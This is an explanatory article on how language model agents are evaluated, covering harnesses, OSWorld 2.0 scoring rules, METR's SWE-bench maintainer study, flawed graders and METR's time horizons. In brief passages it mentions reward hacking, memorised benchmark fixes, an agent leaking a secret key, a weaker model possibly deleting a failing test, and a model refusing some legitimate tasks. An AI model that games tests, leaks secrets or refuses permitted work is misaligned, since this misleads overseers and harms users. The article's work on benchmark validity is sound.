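# How the real-world performance of language model agents is measured, and how it relates to the capability of the underlying model

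## What an agent is, and what there is to measure

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, and in recent systems images, and produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. On its own it can answer a question, but it cannot open a file, press a button or check whether its answer worked. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex work on whole repositories of source code, while computer-use agents operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

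The underlying model is the fully trained language model inside an agent. The harness, which some authors call a scaffold, is the software around the model: the prompts, tools, memory handling, retries and stopping rules. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. It lists six functions for the harness: presenting the surroundings to the model, choosing what goes into the model's input, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state and files, and checking results. A fixed automation script is not an agent under this definition because it does not adapt to changing circumstances.

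### One run, step by step

Suppose a coding agent receives a report that a web shop's monthly sales page leaves out orders from the last day of the month. The harness assembles an input from standing instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling each, and the text of the report. The model has no other information about the shop's code. It outputs a line of text requesting a search for the name of the sales page, but it can't run the search itself. The harness parses the line, checks that the agent has permission to run the command, runs the search inside a sealed-off copy of the project, cuts the output to a manageable length and adds it to the input.

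The model then requests the file that the search found, and finds that the code compares dates with "earlier than" where it needs "earlier than or equal to". The model makes this diagnosis and writes the replacement line, and the harness applies the edit. If the edit does not match the file exactly, one harness returns an error message, while another retries with a looser match. Next the model requests the test suite, and the harness runs it under a time limit and returns the log. The sales page now passes, but a test for invoices fails because the invoice code relied on the old comparison. The model revises its edit and the tests pass. The model then writes a closing message with no further request, so the harness ends the run. The harness would have ended the run earlier if the agent had used up its allowance of steps or money.

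People overlook memory. A long run produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the harness has to shorten or drop older material. If the bug report ended with a warning not to change the invoice format, and a summary omits that warning, a better model will not recover it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put the division of labour into one expression. At step *t* the model draws its action from a probability distribution:

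*a*ₜ ~ π_θ( · | *c*(*s*ₜ) )

Here *s*ₜ is the full state of the run, *c* is the harness's rule for choosing what to show the model, and π_θ is the model with trained weights θ. The model responds only to *c*(*s*ₜ).

After the run ends, a grader determines whether it succeeded. The grader can be a test suite, a check of the final state, a human expert or another model. A benchmark might grade the bug fix with tests that the agent never had access to. In a company, the grader is a colleague who reviews the change and may reject a patch that passes every test because it makes the code harder to maintain.

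### Capability, score and value

Capability, benchmark score and practical value are easily confused. A model's capability is what it could do with good tools, clear instructions and enough time. Researchers infer it from behaviour rather than observing it directly, and their estimate depends on elicitation, the effort they put into prompts, harness and budget to get the model to show what it can do. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed task set that an agent completes under a stated grading rule. Practical value is what an agent adds to work people want done, measured in accepted deliverables, time saved or finished output.

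Zhang and colleagues write the benchmark score as *B*(*M*, *H*), a function of the model and the harness. The score also depends on the grader and the budget, and changing any of the four changes it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, in one harness and 55.4% in another, with the same weights. Changing the grading rule can have as large an effect. Claude Fable 5.1 refuses some tasks that resemble hacking or biological work, so for the tests in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the evaluators let another Claude model take over when it refused. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the same runs score 85.02% if tasks the other model solved count as successes and 79.03% if they count as failures. On SRE Bench, the same runs score 22.90% under the first rule and 10.69% under the second.

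Capability can also rise while a score stays the same, usually because the benchmark has too few hard tasks left. OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks, is an example. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark's successor, cites 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a version called OSWorld-Verified. Dong's *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) gives 83.4% for the newer Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld. The runs were separate, but these scores show no improvement between the two models. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of tasks, while Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Opus 5 at 31% or more in its strongest setting.

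Practical value can rise with no change in capability or score, when an agent becomes cheaper or faster. It can also stay flat while scores rise, because benchmark designers keep the parts of a job that they can grade. For *xbench*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) worked with professional headhunters to build a test for recruitment agents. The test covers information gathering, which takes up more than half of a recruiter's time, but omits salary negotiation and conversations with clients because the researchers had no automated way to test them. An agent could therefore get the top score without taking over any of a headhunter's phone calls. To relate scores to value, Chen and colleagues record how long an expert needs for each task and price that time at the expert's salary, but this values only the tested part of the job.

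### What changes a model

Developers train an underlying model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as training data. "Raw scaling" mostly happened at this stage, through larger networks, more data and more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes). Guo and colleagues describe the gains from this scaling as often direct and predictable for question answering, but they find large gaps in reliability on tasks with many steps, even in frontier models.

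Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning on agent tasks, the model attempts a task in a loop with tools, a grader scores the outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring sequences of actions more likely. Anthropic's review of the Fable 5.1 training data has sections on computer-use environments and on reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task intended. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for a September 2026 model, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, mentions targeted training for professional environments, and also announces a faster version of the company's Codex harness. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these contributed to the resulting improvement.

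An agent can also perform better without any change to the model's weights if it uses more computation at run time, either by reasoning more before each action or by taking more actions. Snorkel AI's leaderboard isolates the effect of the step limit for Claude Opus 4.7 making one tool call per step. The model finished 4.6% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks with a limit of 150 steps, 13% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. The last increase was one task out of 108. GPT-5.5 finished 13% under all three limits. Extra computation helps until something else limits the agent, and that point differs between models.

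The question of what agents add to existing models was fairly clear before developers began training models on agent tasks. When developers first wrapped chat models in loops, the models had little or no practice at using tools, and one could compare a model with and without the loop. Current models have already spent part of their training inside such loops, and they keep the effects of that training when the harness is removed. The same comparison now measures what one piece of software adds to a model that has already practiced with similar software, rather than what agents add as a whole. A cleaner comparison would need a version of the model with the same pretraining and no agent training, and developers rarely publish results for one.

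Researchers disagree about whether an agent's important behaviour comes from the harness or the model. Zhang and colleagues attribute error recovery and coherence over long runs to the harness, and argue that the model can correct itself only through feedback that the harness constructs. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train planning, checking and recovery into the model's weights. The bug-fix run suggests that Zhang and colleagues overstate their case. The harness supplied the test log, but the model issued the call to run the tests, used the log to diagnose the invoice test's failure, and wrote a different edit. A weaker model with the same log might have deleted the failing test.

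### Methods of measurement

Evaluators study agents' work in several ways. In the original OSWorld, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), each task starts from a saved snapshot of a virtual machine, and when the agent stops, a script inspects the machine and returns a reward. SWE-bench Verified runs software tests on an agent's bug fixes. In GDPval, professionals compare an agent's deliverable with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the recruitment part of xbench, a language model scores open-ended answers from 1 to 5. Vending-Bench puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending-machine business and measures how much money it has at the end. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work they involve. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial that randomly assigned, task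 by task, whether experienced open-source developers could use AI tools.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state | Whether files, records and settings end up as the task required | How the agent got there, and damage outside the checked items | OSWorld |
| Automated tests | Whether code behaves correctly in the cases the tests cover | Whether maintainers would accept the code | SWE-bench Verified |
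| Partial credit | How much of a task the agent got right | Whether an unfinished result is of any use | OSWorld 2.0 |
| Expert comparison | Whether a professional prefers the agent's work to a person's | The back-and-forth with a client that produces real work | GDPval |
| Model as judge | Quality of open-ended work, at low cost | Errors that judge and agent have in common | xbench |
| Money earned in a simulated or real business | The net result of many linked decisions | Which decisions mattered, and how much was luck | Vending-Bench |
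| Logs of use | What people actually hand over to AI | What would have happened without it | Anthropic Economic Index |
| Controlled field experiment | The difference that access to AI makes to real work | Models newer than the ones in the trial | METR's 2025 developer trial |

The most common methods of measurement dominate largely because they are fast. A script can grade a new model within hours of its release, while a field experiment takes months, and the model's developer has usually released a successor by the time the results appear.

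A final-state check does not show why an agent failed. An agent that mistypes and an agent that clicks in the wrong place fail the same check, though the two faults need different fixes. Dong's OSWorld-Pro therefore divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, and model judges, which Dong aligned with human annotations, decide which subgoals an agent met. Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro. A final-state check can also miss harmful side effects. In the OSWorld 2.0 experiments, one agent pushed a project to a code-hosting site as instructed and leaked a secret access key with it. XLANG Lab's researchers cover such cases in separate safety reports.

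### OSWorld 2.0 under two scoring rules

OSWorld 2.0 consists of 108 desktop tasks, with 31 self-hosted websites that stand in for services such as email, banking and team chat. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent must file a travel claim by following a PDF guide, taking amounts from receipts and bank records, and finding employee details in an earlier report. It must also respond to an email that arrives halfway through and changes the claim, and ask the user about an inconsistency. A script then checks the final state against a list of checkpoints, on average 27 per task. For results that a script can't check, such as an edited photograph, a language model answers yes-or-no questions. These judgments make up 11.53% of the total score.

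With that many checkpoints, a grader has many chances to pass a wrong answer or fail a correct one. A script that compares only the waypoints of a route would accept driving directions when the user wanted the shortest walk, and one that requires exact formatting would reject a correct answer written differently. To check the tasks for both errors, the researchers had two people complete each one and several agents attempt it.

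The benchmark has two scoring rules. Under full completion, a task counts only if every checkpoint passes. Under partial credit, each task earns a fraction, and the score is the average. The best agent in the *OSWorld 2.0* paper of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning and several tool calls per step, scored 20.6% by the first rule and 54.8% by the second. Both numbers describe the same set of runs. Finished tasks earn full credit, so the two are linked:

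*P* = *B* + (1 − *B*) · *u*

where *P* is the partial score, *B* the share of tasks finished, and *u* the average credit on unfinished tasks. For Opus 4.8 that gives *u* ≈ 0.43. GPT-5.5, with 13.0% and 49.5%, comes out at 0.42. So the two agents got about equally far into the tasks they failed, and Opus 4.8 simply finished more of them. Length made finishing much harder: on tasks that take a person longer than 163 minutes, none of the models in the paper's breakdown by task length finished any.

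OpenAI later reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra, but the 52-point difference from the earlier 20.6% is not a measured gain. OpenAI's table labels the result "v2026.08.08, offline set, partial score", so it uses the more generous scoring rule, partial credit. The nearest counterpart in the June paper is 54.8%, which isn't comparable either. The paper used the 24 June release, and Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, warns that the August release changed both tasks and grading. OpenAI's result also covers only the offline set, a subset of tasks that need no internet access, and is the best at any level of reasoning effort.

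The grader also varies. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for judgments that a script could not make. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests a new harness on the same benchmark, uses the agent's own model as the judge.

The comparison within OpenAI's own table is sounder. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, has 65.7% on the same release, subset and rule, so the gain is about seven points. OpenAI gives no full-completion figure for Astra, but it could plausibly be around 30%, judging by other agents with partial scores near 73%. Steel.dev lists Simular's agent at 73.0% partial and 28.25% full completion, and Snorkel AI has one Opus 5 entry at 73.11% and 33.33%. This estimate is very rough, because Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice with the same effort and tool setting, at 44.33% and 31.43% full completion, without explaining the difference.

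Whether full completion or partial credit better reflects practical value depends on the task. A mostly finished travel claim is worth little until someone submits it, but a mostly finished slide deck may save a person an hour. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, charts full completion. Steel.dev ranks by partial credit because it separates systems better when few tasks get finished. Neither measure includes cost. In the June paper, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per finished task. GPT-5.5 cost about $200 per finished task, and MiniMax M3, which finished only 4.6% of tasks at $2.40 per attempt, cost about $50. Among these three agents, those with higher scores cost more per finished task. These figures exclude the time a person needs to check which attempts succeeded, which for MiniMax M3 means examining more than twenty attempts for every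 success.

Even the measured pace of progress depends on the scale. Between Opus 4.8 and Snorkel AI's run of GPT-5.6 Sol, full completion rose from 20.6% to 27.3% and partial credit from 54.8% to 62.7%. Partial credit rose more in percentage points, but full completion rose more in proportion, by a third compared with a seventh. Researchers can reduce the dependence on any single test by combining many into one score per model, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, but that score still comes from benchmarks. Researchers also need evidence from outside the benchmarks to tell whether practical value rises faster or slower than scores, and whether the model, the harness or the grading rule drives the difference.

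## SWE-bench Verified: passing the tests compared with being merged

Software engineering allows an unusually direct comparison between benchmark scores and practical value. The tasks in SWE-bench come from working open-source projects, so researchers can ask the projects' maintainers whether they would merge an agent's solution. METR did this in a March 2026 study and found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests.

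On GitHub, which hosts these projects, users open issues to report bugs or request features. A developer with a solution submits a pull request containing a patch (the proposed changes to the code). A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews the pull request and either asks for changes or merges it into the main code.

### How an issue becomes a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench by filtering about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and discarded pull requests for which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. In each one, the model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch. On average, the issue is 195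 words long, the code has 438,000 lines, and the human fix changed about 33 of them.

Two sets of tests decide whether a patch succeeds. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the human fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem in the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the human fix, so they catch patches that break something else. In the earlier web shop example, a test for orders on the last day of the month would be fail-to-pass, and the invoice test would be pass-to-pass. The agent doesn't see the new tests that came with the human fix. A patch that fails even one test in either set gets no credit.

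Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests accepted only one particular solution. OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of them, with three developers per task, and released 500 that passed in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). Most of these are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the reviewers expected an experienced engineer who knew the code to finish 91% of them within an hour. These estimates may be optimistic. When METR had engineers fix four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" group, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

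Scores rose very quickly. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench without a loop or tools. A search program picked out some files, and the model wrote a patch in one go. On SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain cite 23% to 33% for GPT-4o and 62% to 70% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, depending on the harness. The best score then rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. The 1.96% is not directly comparable with the later scores, because it comes from a harder set of tasks and because part of the early rise came from putting models into agents at all.

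### METR's study with maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Together they covered 95 of the 500 issues. The patches came from earlier runs by Epoch AI with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only to check whether good patches were failing the tests. In the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

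The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to the date of each issue. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how much progress the patch made towards something they could merge. METR asked them to review as they normally would, but not to object to missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

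Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches without revealing who had written what. Maintainers had merged every one of these in real life. This time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted merge rate = (share of agent patches accepted) ÷ (share of human patches accepted)

If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%, meaning they would accept its patches half as often as the original human patches. There is no need to adjust test scores this way, because all the human patches pass the tests.

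On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. The standard error says how much an estimate would typically vary if METR drew a new sample, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors. A gap of this size is therefore very unlikely to be chance. METR also gives the gap without the adjustment, 34.9 points, and together the two gaps determine the underlying averages. With *T* for the average test score and *M* for the average share that maintainers would merge,

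*T* − *M* = 34.9 and *T* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2

so *T* is about 58% and *M* about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 33%. Put differently, maintainers would merge about 39% of the agent patches that passed the tests, against 68% of the human patches.

The weak point in this calculation is the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches. METR calculated its standard errors as if that figure were exact, but with so small a sample the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would then be between roughly 16 and 30 points, which is still large.

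METR also expressed the result as a time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that an agent completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are unstable because few of the benchmark's tasks are long, so METR relies only on the large difference between the two levels.

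### Did merge rates grow more slowly?

Whether practical value keeps up with scores depends more on the trend than on the gap. METR fitted a straight line through the five models' results by release date. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year less than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. The range within two standard errors is about −1 to 21, so the data do not rule out equal growth.

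The estimate also changes a great deal with the choice of data:

| Data | Average gap, points (standard error) | Shortfall in growth, points a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| State-of-the-art models only, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
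| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The state-of-the-art row leaves out only GPT-5, which did not hold the top score when it came out. GPT-5 is late in the series and had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models, so including it lowers the end of the merge-rate trend line. Without it, merge rates grew 4.1 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a real difference in growth. In scikit-learn, merge rates grew faster than test scores. Every row does, however, show a gap between the levels of the two rates. Five data points are also too few to distinguish a steady rise from a single jump followed by a plateau, and METR does describe a large improvement from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet and a minimal one from there to Opus 4.

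Measuring growth in percentage points has a further problem: as test scores rise, the gap between them and merge rates widens even if maintainers accept the same fraction of passing patches from every model. Applying the same algebra to the growth figures gives test scores that rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates that rose by about 18. Relative to their averages of 58% and 33%, those are increases of 49% and 55% a year. With a constant acceptance fraction, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year, compared with the 9.6 METR observed. METR's data are therefore consistent with a fairly constant share of passing patches being good enough to merge, in which case merge rates and test scores grew at similar relative rates.

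### Why maintainers said no

METR sorted rejections by how serious the main problem was. The mildest category was code quality, where a patch works but is verbose or ignores the project's conventions. Other patches broke code elsewhere in the project, and the worst did not fix the issue, even though they had passed the tests written to check the fix.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. A count of accepted patches does not show when failures become less serious, because a patch with a clumsy variable name and a patch that does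 nothing useful both count as rejections.

For this reason, METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it. The results hardly changed. Agents' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores and rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly, so maintainers' objections to minor details don't fully explain the gap.

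### How far the result carries

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor who forgets a convention gets a comment, changes a few lines and resubmits. METR thinks better prompts and more elicitation could fix many of the quality problems, and explicitly does not claim that the models lack the capability to pass review. The study comes closer to measuring how much work is left for a maintainer after the agent stops. METR suggests that this remaining work makes the developer slowdown in its 2025 trial slightly less surprising.

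The review also differed from normal practice. The maintainers did not have the automated checks that usually run on every pull request, though they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. The issues were old, and a maintainer might have recognised a human patch already in the project. All the agent patches came from one harness, which Epoch AI has since replaced. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that a major upgrade in February 2026 improved scores significantly. METR guesses that a better harness would raise test scores and merge rates about equally, but it did not test this.

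The study's largest limitation is that its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nobody seems to have repeated it with models from 2026. Later models may well produce tidier patches, since most of the improvement between the last two Claude models was in code quality. Repeating the study would take only a few maintainers, a few hundred patches, and a larger set of human-written patches for the baseline.

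A maintainer's acceptance does not prove that a change is valuable either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests in which coding agents claimed to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 sped up the code by the study's criterion, while 9 made no significant improvement or slowed it down. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the fix had any effect. Speed is hard to judge by reading code, so a reviewer who does not measure it has to trust the description. METR's maintainers mostly had to judge whether a bug was gone, which is easier, but they too worked mainly by reading.

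### Graders that err

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides useful terms for a grader's mistakes and an Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmark designers. A benchmark has outcome validity if a passing result means the agent completed the task. It has task validity when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with outcome validity in seven and with task validity in seven. Several could be passed without doing the task.

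The errors can raise or lower scores. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but never their shape or layout in memory, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's overall browser score by 28 points.

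SWE-bench Verified has both kinds of error. Its tests come from pull requests, where a developer wrote them to confirm one particular fix, so they won't necessarily catch every mistake in someone else's fix. One Django issue requires a change in how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human fix converts the password to text first. The benchmark's test uses only a password that is already text, so 25 agent patches that left out the conversion passed.

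Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for such holes systematically. They had a language model write additional tests for the code around each fix, then had it write wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and added tests to catch those. They strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks. The 30 leading agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about one in five. The top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. An earlier project, UTBoost, had strengthened the tests for only 10 tasks and lowered the same agent's score by one point, so the number of errors researchers find in a benchmark evidently depends on how thoroughly they search.

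Stricter tests also mislabel some patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues had to remove or revise new tests for 53 tasks before the main evaluation because the tests depended on details of the human fix. Some such tests remained. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) rechecked 90 Django patches that the strengthened tests had labelled. Of the 60 labelled wrong, 8 were correct, and most of these had been rejected because a test required a function name or message wording that the issue never mentioned. Of the 30 labelled correct, 3 were wrong. These errors are too few to overturn the finding that many passing patches do not work, but they mean that one in five is probably somewhat too high for the patches that the new tests rejected, and that the tests still miss other bad patches.

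Yu and colleagues' tests check only what the code does. The maintainers in METR's study could also reject working code that they would not want to maintain, so weak tests can explain only part of the gap METR found.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) mainly examines the opposite error, rejecting correct work. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced details that the issue did not specify. For one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name, so an agent can fix the problem and still fail because it chose another name. In 26 more,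 the tests checked functionality that the issue did not describe. A task in the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests check for all of them.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, and would be far too high for the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks alone, however, are 16.4% of the 500. That is well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Let *q* be the share of an agent's patches that are really correct, *r* the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and *f* the share of wrong patches that they accept. The benchmark score is then

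*B* = *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*f*

When agents are weak, *q* is small, and the score is distorted mostly by wrong patches that pass the tests. As *q* approaches 1, the score approaches 1 − *r*. If the 82 flawed tasks rejected every correct patch, a perfect engineer who had never seen the human fixes would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvements in ability to raise it.

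An agent could score higher if its model had memorized the human fixes. OpenAI found signs of this in every frontier model it tested, including its own. Each could reproduce the human patch or the exact wording of the issue for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included the fact that a parameter called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the issue did not, had appeared in Django around version 4.1. Such memorization raises an agent's score without making it more useful on a company's private code. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

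Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* has harder tasks, with human fixes that average 107 lines across four files. It takes its 731 public tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them, and another 276 from startups' private code. People also rewrote vague issues and listed the requirements. At launch the best agents solved about 23% of the public tasks. Eight months later the top score was 80.3%.

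OpenAI audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Most of the problems were familiar: tests that required unstated details, and descriptions that left out what the tests required. The engineers' most common complaint, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark, was that tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The agents' review caught fewer than half as many of these cases. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

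A model that solved every sound task and failed all 200 broken ones would score 72.6%, so the top score of 80.3% means that the model passed at least 56 of the tasks classed as broken in the lower of the two counts. Some of those tests may have been too lenient, and in other cases the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The score alone cannot distinguish these passes from real solutions. Morph, a software vendor, reports that Scale released a validated set of 642 public tasks in September 2026, which should remove some of the known faults. The revised set still judges success with a test suite, so it does not measure how many of the passing patches a maintainer would merge.

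## METR's time horizon: how long a task an agent can finish

When a benchmark becomes too easy for agents, evaluators build a harder one, but a score of 80% on the old benchmark can't be compared directly with 30% on the new one. METR's time horizon provides a common unit, the time humans take to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks and models going back to 2019.

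### From working hours to a horizon

In one of the shortest tasks, the agent picks out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes. In one of the longest, the agent has to make a trading simulator 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, which is a full day's work for a professional. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a script scores every one.

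METR pays people with about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial run of the task.

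The agents then attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task, while METR now runs it six times. METR sets a pass mark at human level for tasks that have graded scores. On the eight-hour machine learning tasks, for instance, an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

That leaves a table of human times and success rates, to which METR fits a logistic curve:

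*p* = σ( β · (log *h* − log *t*) ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and β are fitted for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an invented agent attempts four tasks eight times each:

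| Human time | Successes in 8 runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 87% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 35% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 13% |

The best fit has *h* = 2 hours and β ≈ 0.62 (using base-2 logarithms). The agent never attempted a two-hour task, so its horizon is read from the fitted curve, which crosses 50% between the one-hour and four-hour results. The same curve crosses 80% at about 26 minutes. Real agents in the original paper have a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

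The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new results. Long tasks, in METR's sense, are those like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

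A 50% success rate at a given task length could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. GPT-5 was in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. A company that wants to delegate two-hour tasks would therefore gain a lot from knowing which of its tasks the agent can do reliably, but it can't learn this from the time horizon alone.

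### The series so far

METR has changed both its tasks and its fitting procedure, so a chart that combines horizons from different dates should label them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This kind of mistake affects strong agents most. They pass most of the tasks, so if the penalty makes the fitted curve too flat, it crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

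| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (interval) | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) | TH1.1, before correction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min (32–106 min) | TH1.1, before correction |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min (74–201 min) | TH1.1, before correction |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min (117–480 min) | TH1.1, before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min (170–729 min) | TH1.1, before correction |
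| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 h | TH1.1, after correction |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 h | TH1.1, after correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h (5–66 h) | TH1.1, after correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 2026 | at least 16 h | TH1.1, after correction |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | November 2026 suite |

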